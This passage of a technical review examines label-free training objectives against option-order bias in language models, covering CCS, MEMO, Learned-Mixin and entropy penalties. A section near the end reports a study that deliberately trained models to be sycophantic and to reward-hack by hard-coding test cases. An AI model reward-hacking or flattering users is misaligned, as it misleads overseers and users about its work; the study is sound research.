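Probes trained without the confidence term did little better than guessing, while those trained with only that term did nearly as well as full CCS. This suggests that the term does more than prevent the even split, since otherwise the last column should have matched the first.

Schouten and Bloem explain this by the variance of the hidden states. A probe becomes confident by using a direction along which the states vary widely. The two texts of a pair differ mainly in whether they are true, so truth is often one of the largest differences left after the averages are subtracted. On IMDB, probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Training for consistency alone led to directions with hardly any variance, where every probability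 is close to 0.5 and each pair therefore sums to about 1 regardless of content.

A confidence term can evidently help a model find the right distinction, as well as keep it away from a uniform distribution, which is encouraging for Guda and colleagues' penalty. But it does so by amplifying whatever varies most. In CCS that is usually truth, because the researchers built the pairs that way and removed the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" beforehand. In a model that answers by position, the position offset varies most between answer distributions, so the penalty may amplify that instead.

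Consistency should therefore count only relative to the overall spread. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of a pair's two states along some direction of unit length, with zero in the middle. Perfect consistency means $a=-b$. One of the two losses that Schouten and Bloem propose takes the inconsistency and subtracts the spread:

$$(a+b)^2-(a^2+b^2)=2ab .$$

A pair scores zero if both its values are zero, and well below zero if they are far apart on opposite sides of zero. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor the even split, so the loss needs no confidence term. The best direction is an eigenvector of a matrix, which a computer can find in one calculation without a random starting point. On the datasets where CCS is reliable, the eigenvector has almost the same accuracy. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point, and the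 eigenvector's was 82%.

An earlier variant leads to the same product in a different way. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, look for a plane in which each statement's state is the mirror image of its negation's. The squared distance between one state and the reflection of the other equals the original squared distance between the two states plus $4ab$. A direction without variance doesn't change that distance, so it offers no improvement. Earlier still, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, rebuilt the loss from the sums and differences of paired states.

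The same idea would need a change before it could work for option order, because a language model can shrink its logits freely, whereas the probes' direction has a fixed length. In the example with a content gap $c$ of 1 and a position gap $d$ of 2, X's logit advantage is $c+d$ in one ordering and $c-d$ in the other, and the counterpart of $ab$ is $d^2-c^2$. This is 3 for the biased model, 0.03 for the flattened one and −1 for the repaired one, so flattening still removes nearly all of the loss.

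The share of the variation that comes from position, $d^2/(c^2+d^2)$, avoids this problem. It is 0.8 for the biased model, stays at 0.8 when every logit is divided by ten, and is zero after the repair. Unlike Guda and colleagues' loss, it also stops rewarding confidence once the position gap is gone. However, the ratio is undefined for a uniform model, and training on it would probably be unstable near that point.

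CCS is still used, now partly to measure consistency instead of truth. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies it to harmful and safe statements and measures whether a model's internal representations stay consistent when a statement's polarity flips. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for probes of this kind.

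### MEMO and the entropy of an average

MEMO's loss is the entropy of a prediction averaged over altered copies of an input, so it penalizes both uncertain predictions and disagreement among them. Zhang and colleagues designed it for image classifiers that encounter unfamiliar conditions after training, such as noise or fog. For each test image, MEMO averages the classifier's predictions on the altered copies and takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of that average. It then labels the original image with the adjusted classifier and restores the original weights before the next image.

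A loss that rewarded only agreement would allow uniform predictions, while one that rewarded only confidence would allow the model to predict a different class for each copy. To see how much each reward contributes, Zhang and colleagues tested two replacements for the loss. The first was the mean entropy of the separate predictions, which rewards only confidence. The second was the cross-entropy between pairs of predictions, which they intended to reward only agreement.

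| Test set | No adjustment | MEMO | Confidence only | Cross-entropy between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 22.5 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 49.4 | 40.6 | 41.2 | not tested |
| ImageNet-R | 52.3 | 43.8 | 44.2 | not tested |
| ImageNet-A | 73.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 | not tested |

These are error rates in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where the figure is a rescaled error. The CIFAR results come from a small convolutional network and the ImageNet results from a vision transformer.

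Confidence alone accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, it gives 2.5 of MEMO's 2.9 points, and on ImageNet-A it does very slightly better than MEMO. Agreement adds a little on most of the test sets.

How much agreement would achieve by itself is unknown, because the last column doesn't isolate it. The cross-entropy between two predictions is

$$H(p_i,p_j)=H(p_i)+\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j),$$

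so it contains the entropy of each prediction. Two copies that both get 50/50 have a cross-entropy of 0.693, and two that both get 90/10 have 0.325. This loss therefore rewards confidence as well, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as not doing so. The KL part alone would isolate agreement, and it would also reopen the uniform shortcut. The missing test is thus the same one as for Guda and colleagues' method.

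The finding that confidence alone is nearly enough does not extend to option order. Before any adjustment, the network classified more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10-C images correctly, so strengthening its leading class usually strengthened the correct one. A position-dominated language model has a different leading answer in each ordering, and lowering the entropy of each ordering would widen the position gap, as the slopes in the two-option example showed.

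Simple averaging is a strong alternative here, as it was for Guda and colleagues. Averaging the predictions across the copies, without changing any weights, also cuts the CIFAR-10 error to 7.3% and comes within 0.3 points of MEMO on CIFAR-10-C. MEMO has a larger advantage on ImageNet-R, where its error is 43.8% compared with 49.0% for averaging. Part of that difference comes from a separate correction to the network's internal statistics, which MEMO includes by default. Used alone, this correction lowers the error by 1.2 points on the same test set.

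A classifier can still minimize MEMO's loss by giving every image the same label with complete confidence, which brings the entropy of the average to zero. The classifier tended to end up doing this in preliminary tests where Zhang and colleagues let the weights keep changing from one image to the next instead of resetting them. They suggest changing fewer of the weights or keeping them close to the original ones. Kang and Guo's 2026 loss counters this failure directly by rewarding a classifier for giving different predictions to different images.

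Guda and colleagues also train continuously over many questions. Their bias term prevents the model from always choosing the same letter, but not from following a fixed rule about content, such as always choosing the longest option.

### Learned-Mixin +H and a confident bias model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, penalize entropy to remove bias, but their penalty makes the biased model more confident rather than the one being debiased. They address shortcuts in labeled training data. In one set of questions about images, for example, "tennis" is the most common answer to questions that begin "What sport", so a model can do well without using the image.

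They first train a bias-only model that can use nothing but the shortcut, such as the type of question. Then they train the main model in combination with it. If $p$ is the main model's prediction and $b$ the bias-only model's, the combined prediction is

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}\big(\log p+g\,\log b\big),$$

and the training loss compares $\hat p$ with the correct answer. Where the shortcut works, $b$ already supplies the answer, so the main model gains little by learning it too. For testing, the researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone. The number $g$, which is never negative, sets how much the combination relies on the shortcut. The system learns to choose it for each example, hence the name Learned-Mixin.

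That freedom creates the degenerate solution. If $g$ is zero, the bias-only model's contribution is uniform and has no effect, and the main model learns the shortcut after all. Clark and colleagues therefore add

$$R=w\,H\big(\text{softmax}(g\,\log b)\big)$$

to the loss, where $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the bias-only model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy of its contribution is 1.10 at $g=0$, 0.90 at $g=1$ and 0.14 at $g=5$, so minimizing $R$ pushes $g$ up.

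The penalty worked as intended on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with added sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it. It raised the average of $g$ from 0.13 to 5.16 and the main model's score by more than nine points. Without the penalty, the main model did no better than a model with no debiasing. The table compares results with and without the penalty on test sets where the shortcut leads to wrong answers, and gives the penalty's effect on ordinary test data.

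| Task | Weight $w$ | Score without penalty | Score with penalty | Change on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference with an artificial clue | 0.005 | 77.80 | 77.90 | −0.29 |
| HANS, sentence inference (BERT) | 0.03 | 64.00 | 66.15 | −0.32 |
| TriviaQA-CP, questions about people | 0.2 | 41.31 | 44.37 | −1.25 |
| VQA-CP, questions about images | 0.36 | 48.69 | 52.05 | not reported |
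| TriviaQA-CP, questions about places | 0.4 | 41.15 | 47.77 | −3.90 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 2.0 | 42.25 | 51.84 | −4.45 |

The weights span a factor of 400. Larger weights go with larger gains, and with larger losses on ordinary data, but this doesn't establish that raising the weight on any one task would help. Clark and colleagues report a single nonzero weight for each task. They selected it on the test set itself because they had no other data with the same kind of shift, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. With the artificial clue, $g$ didn't fall to zero in the first place, so a penalty was barely needed. If the best weight varies this much between tasks, $\lambda=0.1$ probably didn't suit every model and dataset that Guda and colleagues used.

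The penalty also raises $g$ on examples where the shortcut is wrong. For a training picture of 17 birds with the question "How many birds?", the bias-only model favored the answer 2. Learned-Mixin set $g$ to 0.17 without the penalty and 1.95 with it. The damage is limited because the main model must outweigh the bias-only model for the combined answer to match the correct label.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, tried the 2019 methods with a fairly capable small model in place of the bias-only one. The main model then avoided valid strategies as well as shortcuts, and its accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance. Their new method trains both models together and gives the small one its own loss on the correct labels, with a weight of 0.2 in all the main experiments. That loss trains the small model to make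 useful predictions, so this version doesn't need an entropy penalty.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, had less success with Learned-Mixin. When they used a bias-only model that counted swear words, accuracy at recognizing toxic tweets fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false alarm rate on tweets that mention a minority identity inoffensively rose from 10.2% to 14.0%.

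### How the terms compare

| Method | What the term measures | What it applies to | Where its gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guda and colleagues | entropy of the language model's answers | each ordering separately | uniform answers, certain answers |
| CCS | square of the probe's smaller probability | one of the two statements in a pair | smaller probability near 0 |
| MEMO | entropy of the classifier's averaged prediction | the average over altered copies | uniform average, certain predictions |
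| Learned-Mixin +H | entropy of the bias-only model's contribution | each example separately | $g=0$, uniform $b$, certain contribution |

The three entropy terms have their weakest gradients where they are most needed. For Learned-Mixin +H, the slope of the entropy with respect to $g$ is $-g$ times the variance of $\log b$ under the contribution's own probabilities, so it is zero when $g = 0$ and the combination ignores the bias-only model completely. MEMO's gradient is also zero when confident predictions average to a uniform distribution.

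The term in CCS has a different slope. With two options and a leading probability of $p$, the term is the square of the smaller probability, $(1-p)^2$, and its slope with respect to the logit gap is $-2p(1-p)^2$. The table compares the size of the two slopes.

| Leading probability | Entropy | Squared smaller probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.237 |
| 0.82 | 0.224 | 0.053 |
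| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.0002 |

The squared-probability term pushes hardest when the model's probabilities are evenly split and has almost no effect once the model is fairly sure. Both properties look useful for debiasing, since the term would resist collapse from the start and cause less overconfidence later.

This term would not solve the problem of direction, however. When the model's answer probabilities are nearly uniform, the term's average over the two orderings falls in proportion to the larger of the content and position gaps, which in a position-dominated model is the position gap. If the term replaced entropy in Guda and colleagues' loss, at the same weight of 0.1, and the network could only scale its logits, training would settle at a position gap of about 0.05 logits. The model would no longer be exactly uniform, but it would still choose by position, giving its preferred answer a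 probability barely above one half.

Averaging predictions before computing entropy, as MEMO does, makes the entropy term push the model in a better direction, because position offsets largely cancel in the average and content preferences don't. Labels provide a better direction still, but only one of the four methods, Learned-Mixin +H, uses them. In the other three, a confident wrong answer gets as low a loss as a confident right one, provided the model gives it consistently.

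## Confident and consistent answers can still be wrong

Guda and colleagues argue that bias can be measured without knowing the correct answers, because an option's probability should stay the same in every ordering whether the option is right or wrong. This supports using a label-free metric, but it doesn't explain why label-free training should leave a model at least as accurate as before. For accuracy to hold up, the pretrained model must already favour the right content, training must remove the effects of position without disturbing that preference, and the entropy penalty must then sharpen it.

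### What the untuned model leans towards

When Guda and colleagues averaged the untuned models' answers over orderings, the leading option was correct on 60% of questions on average across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy ranged from 33% for Phi-2 on TeleQnA to 95% for Qwen on QASC. The leading option is therefore a useful guide on the whole, but in five of the twelve combinations it was wrong more often than right. Making the models more confident in that option in those cases would produce mostly confident errors.

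Removing position effects can even lower accuracy. Phi-2 scored 55% on ARC in the original ordering and 45% after averaging. Suppose that the right one of two options has a probability of 0.6 in one ordering and 0.3 in the other. A single ordering then gives the right answer half the time, but the average is 0.45, so the averaged answer is always wrong. (Given the other contradictions in the paper's figures, Phi-2's drop could also be a mistake in the table.)

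The loss also doesn't require a model to keep its original preferences. Llama lost about 200 correct answers on MedMCQA while its PBM fell to nearly zero. A preference that survives training may not favor the correct answer either, because the loss treats anything that moves with an option when the answers are reordered as part of that option's content.

### Every answer key can reach the lowest loss

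A model can give the same answer in every ordering, with high confidence, and still be wrong. Burns and colleagues hoped that consistency and confidence would indicate knowledge in contrast-consistent search (CCS), whose loss rewards a probe for both. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the CCS loss is compatible with any set of answers.

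A probe can reach zero loss even if its output depends only on an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether its text has an even number of letters. If $h$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't, the probe can output $p^+=h$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-=1-h$ for the "No" text. The two outputs sum to 1, so the consistency term is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence term is also zero.

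Another theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any trained probe, we can choose a new set of answers and replace both outputs $p$ with $1-p$ wherever a new answer differs from the probe's own. The sum of the two outputs stays equally far from 1. The corrected confidence term is the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, and the replacement only reorders those four numbers. The loss therefore stays the same whatever answers we choose.

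Guda and colleagues' loss can also be low when a model's answers are wrong. If a model puts nearly all its probability on the same answer in every ordering, the bias and entropy terms are both close to zero, however the model chose that answer. Swapping the probabilities of two answers to a question in every ordering also leaves the loss unchanged, because the bias term averages over the answers and entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. The run on ARC could have used at most 320 four-option questions. That many questions have $4^{320}$ possible answer keys, more than $10^{192}$, and a model could reach the same loss with any of them.

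The theorems prove that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them, and a linear probe might not be able to express most of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. The CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, though many identified the appended word perfectly.

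A more realistic distraction worked better still. The prompts described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said at random that she found the review positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and mostly ignored the review. (They may not represent her opinion as such. As the researchers point out, a probe could succeed just by checking whether the word attributed to Alice matches the label at the end of the text.)

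In another test, the prompt showed Alice correctly naming the topics of several texts, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt gave no opinion on the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given on new company texts, although they did well on the other topics. Two simpler methods, clustering and principal component analysis, were still highly accurate on the company texts.

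Consistency seems to have contributed little to what the probes learned. CCS and principal component analysis, which doesn't use consistency, agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would have. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that a probe trained for confidence follows whatever varies most.

### How much the starting point settles

There is a decent argument that fine-tuning is less likely than a CCS probe to settle on arbitrary answers. A CCS probe starts from random numbers, and in the Banana test those numbers alone determined whether it learned the appended word. A language model already has its own answers when fine-tuning starts. LoRA matrices normally have no effect at first, and a short run with a small learning rate changes the model little. To reach most of the $10^{192}$ answer keys, training would have to reverse preferences that the entropy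 penalty is strengthening.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that confident and consistent answers can still be wrong. They trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 math problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each, and rewarded it only for giving high probability to its own output. On 22 problems, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence grew. The most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

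Their analysis of majority voting explains why reversals are rare. Here the reward goes to whichever final answer the model gives most often. Let $p$ be the probability of that answer, and let $\beta$ set how strongly a second term holds the model to its current behavior. The best possible response to one round of rewards satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac1\beta .$$

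With $\beta=1$, three full updates would raise the majority answer's probability $p$ from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each update, but in the same direction, and the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. The proof that $p$ approaches 1 assumes that the majority answer never changes.

Brief training on few questions also limits damage elsewhere. When He and colleagues rewarded majority answers for 600 steps, performance stayed stable with training sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with sets of 512 or more. The run on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting distribution as the run on 32. Guda and colleagues' run on ARC used up to 320 questions, which falls between 128 and 512, a range He and colleagues didn't test, but it was probably much shorter than 600 steps.

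But a stable training run doesn't correct errors. He et al. also chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training raised the model's scores on two separate math competitions, but after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32 problems, and the model's answers to them had grown more consistent.

Starting from a pretrained model is therefore a better reply to the theorems than to the Alice experiments. Training is unlikely to make a model answer by the parity of letters if it ignored parity before. But if the model already gives weight to a stated opinion, that weight is part of the content score from the start. Suppose the facts favor X by 0.5 logits and a remark in the question favors Y by 1. Y then has a probability of 0.62 in both orderings, and PBM is zero. Only the entropy penalty still has a gradient, and it raises the probability of Y.

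Guda and colleagues report no direct test of this, though one would be easy to add. They could insert a randomly chosen opinion into each question, fine-tune with the penalized loss, and compare how often the model's answer matches the opinion before and after.

### Sharpening an existing skew

The penalty's sharpening of the model's remaining preferences is the least doubtful part of the argument, but also the part most likely to do harm. On each question, the penalty gives the largest boost to the option the model already favors. If the same fault affects the model's preferences on many questions, the penalty strengthens that fault too.

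Kang and Guo trace how this happens in models that match images with class names. Such a model turns both the image and each name into a direction in space and picks the name that lies closest. Blur or noise makes the directions of different images bunch together. Let every image lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one shared direction, let $\rho$ be the lead of the nearest class over the runner-up along that direction, and let $\tau$ be the temperature, a small number that divides the scores before softmax. If $\rho$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the average probability of the nearest class among $K$ classes is at least

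$$1-(K-1)\,e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau}.$$

With 1,000 classes, a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.12 and a distance of 0.02, the model would give 66% of its probability to one class before any adaptation began. It also ranks that class first for every image, so the bound already used for answer slots applies, and the class receives all the probability as entropy minimization drives the mean entropy to zero. Guda and colleagues' bias term prevents this for slots, but not when the model follows a rule about content, such as ranking the longest option first.

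*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) reports such skews before and after entropy minimization. One classifier was trained to recognize breast tumors in tissue images from one hospital and then applied to images from other hospitals. Another classified everyday images that the researchers had degraded. The shares are percentages of all predictions.

| New images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
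|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Everyday images, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Everyday images, heavy fog | geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

For hospital 5, the classifier ended up labeling every tumor image as normal. Nielen and colleagues explain that the change of hospital had already pushed more than half of the tumor images across the classifier's decision boundary. Adaptation changed only the network's normalization layers, so the boundary stayed fixed, and lowering entropy moved the misclassified images further onto the normal side. Each update then started from more skewed predictions than the last. Training became stable when they gave images from overpredicted classes less weight in the loss, which supports their explanation.

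Entropy minimization doesn't always amplify a skew, however. For hospital 4, it brought the predicted share closer to the truth. At least for this network and these hospitals, the skew grew when the starting share was 85% but not when it was 63%. Someone debiasing a language model without labels would have trouble knowing whether its skew was mild enough to avoid amplification, because measuring the skew requires knowing at least how often each kind of answer is correct.

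### Rewards for confidence in language models

Rewarding a language model only for confidence can improve its reasoning. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write out solutions and rewarded low average entropy over the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a much harder competition. Except on the grade-school set GSM8K, the models were trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

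Part of such a gain can come from learning to put the answer where the grader looks for it. The researchers tested this by training models with a reward for correct format alone. The confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons, but the format reward produced a good share of the improvement, especially on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions and the only multiple-choice test among the five. Averaged over six models, accuracy on GPQA was 23.5% before training, 29.1% with the format reward and 31.9% with the confidence reward, so the format reward alone achieved two thirds of the gain. On the Qwen model above, rewards assigned by coin toss did as well on average as the format reward.

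These results also depend on how the models answer. A model that samples its answers can become more accurate through sharpening even if its ranking of the options stays the same. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 60% of questions, where that answer ranks first, and 0.2 on the rest, where another option ranks higher. Sampling gives the right answer 44% of the time before sharpening and 60% after complete sharpening. Guda and colleagues instead take the most probable option, which would be right on 60% of these questions both before and after, so sharpening alone can't raise accuracy under their method.

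The improvement can also be short-lived. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to lower its entropy on a single problem. After ten steps, its average score on six math, logic and coding tests rose from 29.2 to 51.1. The training loss kept falling, but average math performance peaked around step 10 and then declined. They call this overconfidence and conclude that the method reshapes what a model already has instead of teaching it anything.

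Their other models bear that out. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, gained only 0.7 points, and a model that had already been through reinforcement learning fell from 44.1 to 39.1. Average scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. The training loss contains no labels, but the procedure around it does. Gao and colleagues chose the sail problem because the model's answers to it were right on some attempts and wrong on others, and they found the best stopping point from test scores. (The answer listed for the problem is 12.8. Working it out gives 12.7.)

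He et al. found the same rise and fall with all five of the confidence and agreement rewards they tried on a set of about 17,000 problems. Tuning only delayed the fall, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Meanwhile, the model's reward for agreeing with itself kept rising, so training would have seemed to be going well to someone watching only that reward.

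Wrong answers seem to drive the decline. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on correct labels, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority answers, performance rose and then fell sharply, and those answers had been getting less accurate before the drop. Removing the wrong ones kept training stable, but identifying them requires correct labels.

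### What a probability of 99% should mean

Sharpening can make a model's probabilities worse without changing any of its answers. A calibrated model that is right 60% of the time gives its answers a probability of 0.6, not 0.99. The table shows how log loss and squared error change as a model that is right on 60% of two-option questions states higher confidence. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, and squared error is the average squared difference between that probability and 1. Lower is better for both.

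| Stated confidence | Log loss | Squared error | Entropy penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.067 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.392 | 0.006 |

At 0.99, the model scores far worse than one that always assigns 50%, the useless answer the penalty was meant to prevent. Yet the penalty is smallest there. If the model answers consistently, the bias term is zero in all four rows, so the total label-free loss is also lowest in the bottom row.

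The difference between the two models doesn't affect a benchmark that counts only top answers, but it matters when someone uses the probabilities. Suppose a hospital or a court has a human review every answer with a confidence below 0.9. The human would see all of the calibrated model's answers, including every mistake, but none of the sharpened model's, so the 40% of its answers that are wrong would go through. Overconfidence also makes an average of several models' probabilities less reliable, because one overconfident model can outweigh several cautious ones.

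Some questions have no single right answer. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) use "calibrated" in a different sense for these questions, to mean that a model's probabilities match the chances described in the text. In one prompt, someone draws a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red ones. The probability of red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, increased the total probability that models gave to the valid options but concentrated too much of it on one option. Many models were also influenced by the order of the options. GPT-4o-mini often chose the color named first, and Llama-3.1-8B often chose the one named second.

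Removing position bias should leave two equally good options evenly split, but the entropy penalty amplifies any accidental preference for one of them. When the content gap is near zero, the penalty widens it at a rate proportional to its size, so a gap of 0.01 grows by the same percentage per step as a gap of 0.1 but takes longer to become large. Lovering and colleagues describe a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones, perhaps because of its name. Such a model would pass every test of option order. In a judge comparing two equally good responses, the same process would turn ties into wins for a favored style.

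If a model is asked which of four sealed envelopes holds a prize, it should give each a probability of 0.25. A model that puts 0.99 on one envelope is still right a quarter of the time, but its average log loss is 4.28 instead of 1.386. The uniform distribution is the best available answer here, not a collapse, yet the entropy penalty would push the model away from it, and no other term in the loss would push back. Adding "I can't know" as an option has the same weakness as offering judges "Equal", since the model could always choose it.

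Suppose 55% of people support a policy, 30% oppose it and 15% are undecided. A researcher who uses a model to simulate 1,000 survey respondents wants about 550 supporters, 300 opponents and 150 undecided. That distribution has an entropy of 0.97, out of a maximum of 1.10, so the penalty on it is close to the highest possible. If the model instead put 0.99 on support, the simulated survey would have almost no opponents. Certainty would be fine if the model were asked which view is most common, since that question has one right answer.

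Guda and colleagues trained on exam questions, which rarely raise these problems. The researchers suggest attaching the trained LoRA matrices only when the model answers multiple-choice questions, which would protect its other uses. But surveys and comparisons between responses are multiple-choice questions too, and the format doesn't show whether the model should settle on a single answer.

### Consistency training on models that already misbehave

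The errors discussed so far concern facts and probabilities, but Africa and Mani looked at whether training for consistency can also strengthen bad behavior. None of their seven methods reorders answer options, so their work bears only indirectly on option-order training. Like that training, though, the methods use the model's own outputs as a target.

The researchers first fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. Sycophantic models confirmed a user's wrong arithmetic. Reward-hacking models exploited flaws in how a task was scored, such as by hard-coding the test cases. Models with emergent misalignment had been trained on bad advice in a narrow area, such as risky financial tips, but misbehaved more broadly. Models with a spurious correlation had learned to rate restaurants partly by whether a review mentioned ambiance. They then applied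 each consistency method and measured the misbehavior again.

The table shows the share of runs, across all methods, in which misbehavior fell. The last column shows the average change, in percentage points, for activation consistency training, which trains a model to have the same internal states whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue.

| Induced behavior | Runs | Runs in which it fell | Change with activation training |
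|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | +18.8 |

(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but these add up to 682. It seems to have counted 80 runs instead of 160 for two of the methods.)

The method more than halved the rate of reward hacking in some cases, but it made sycophancy much more common. Africa and Mani think this is because sycophancy was the more stable behavior. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. When a smaller and a larger model labeled the same prompts, their outputs differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training a model on what its attempts have in common tends to weaken behavior that varies between attempts and reinforce behavior that is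 always present.

A control experiment helps separate the effects of consistency from those of ordinary self-training. The researchers fine-tuned models on a single output per prompt, without comparing or selecting outputs. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, so that benefit didn't require consistency. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. It rose by 4.2 points when the model generated three outputs and trained on the one it was most confident in. Of the seven methods, this is the closest to an entropy penalty. The reason for the rise is unclear, because confident outputs were barely more likely to be misaligned than hesitant ones in most of the cases the researchers examined.

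The effect also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have had no training in following instructions, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. An earlier study of activation training reported less sycophancy, but it began with ordinary models that mostly answered clean prompts honestly, so consistency training spread those honest answers to other prompts. The misbehavior in these experiments was artificial, other language models did much of the grading, and the largest models had only one run per condition. It is therefore uncertain how far the numbers apply to faults that arise naturally. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before training a model for consistency, and testing for them again afterwards.

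## Other ways to reduce order bias without losing confidence

An entropy penalty is one way to keep a model from settling on uniform answers. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues warn that consistency objectives in general can have degenerate solutions. They suggest either also training on an ordinary objective or limiting how far the model drifts from its pretrained behavior. Averaging a model's answers over orderings avoids the problem because it involves no training.

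### Averaging over orderings

When Guda and colleagues chose the option with the highest mean probability over orderings, accuracy rose in eleven of their twelve combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | TeleQnA | MedMCQA | QASC | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.5 | +0.8 | +21.0 | +3.5 |
| Phi-2 | +7.1 | +1.0 | +30.3 | −9.7 |
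| Llama-3.2-3B | +6.2 | +1.4 | +34.8 | +1.9 |

The median gain is about 3 points. The large gains are all on QASC, where the paper gives conflicting starting accuracies for Qwen and Phi-2.

Averaging can lower accuracy, as it apparently did for Phi-2 on ARC, but it can't raise the average log loss. The negative logarithm is a convex function, so for the right answer $o^*$

$$-\log \bar P(o^*)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi -\log P_\pi(o^*) .$$

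In the earlier example with a content gap of 1 and a position gap of 2, X has a probability of 0.953 in one order and 0.269 in the other. Averaging the two probabilities cuts the mean log loss from 0.68 to 0.49 if X is right, and from 1.68 to 0.94 if Y is right.

Averaging and alphabetical sorting both bring PBM to zero, but averaging is better because it puts each option in every position. If the options were sorted before the model read them, the model would see the same text whatever order they arrived in, so PBM would be zero after a single pass. The model would still have its position bias, which would now favor answers that begin with certain letters.

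The cost is the extra orderings. Guda and colleagues reduce it by caching. In the language models they use, a token's internal state depends only on the tokens before it. The question comes before the options, so its states are identical in every ordering. Their method, BaQCKV, computes these states once, stores them, and processes only the options again. With $k$ orderings, $q$ tokens of question and context, and $o$ tokens of options, the share of tokens saved is

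$$\frac{(k-1)\,q}{k\,(q+o)} .$$

For a 60-token question with 40 tokens of options, 24 orderings take 2,400 tokens without caching and 1,020 with it, a saving of 57.5%. More orderings can't raise the saving above 60%, the question's share of the text. The measured savings were 36% to 55% of tokens and 84% to 95% of running time. Running the orderings side by side in a batch probably explains why time fell more. (The paper's text also mentions token savings of over 90%, but its table has savings that large only for time.)

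Even with caching, averaging 24 orderings takes about 11 to 15 times as many tokens as reading one. Caching helps less when a model grades two long responses. With a 100-token prompt and 800 tokens of responses, caching saves less than 6% of the tokens needed to read both orders. If the model writes out its reasoning, it must do so separately for each ordering, and caching the question doesn't shorten the reasoning.

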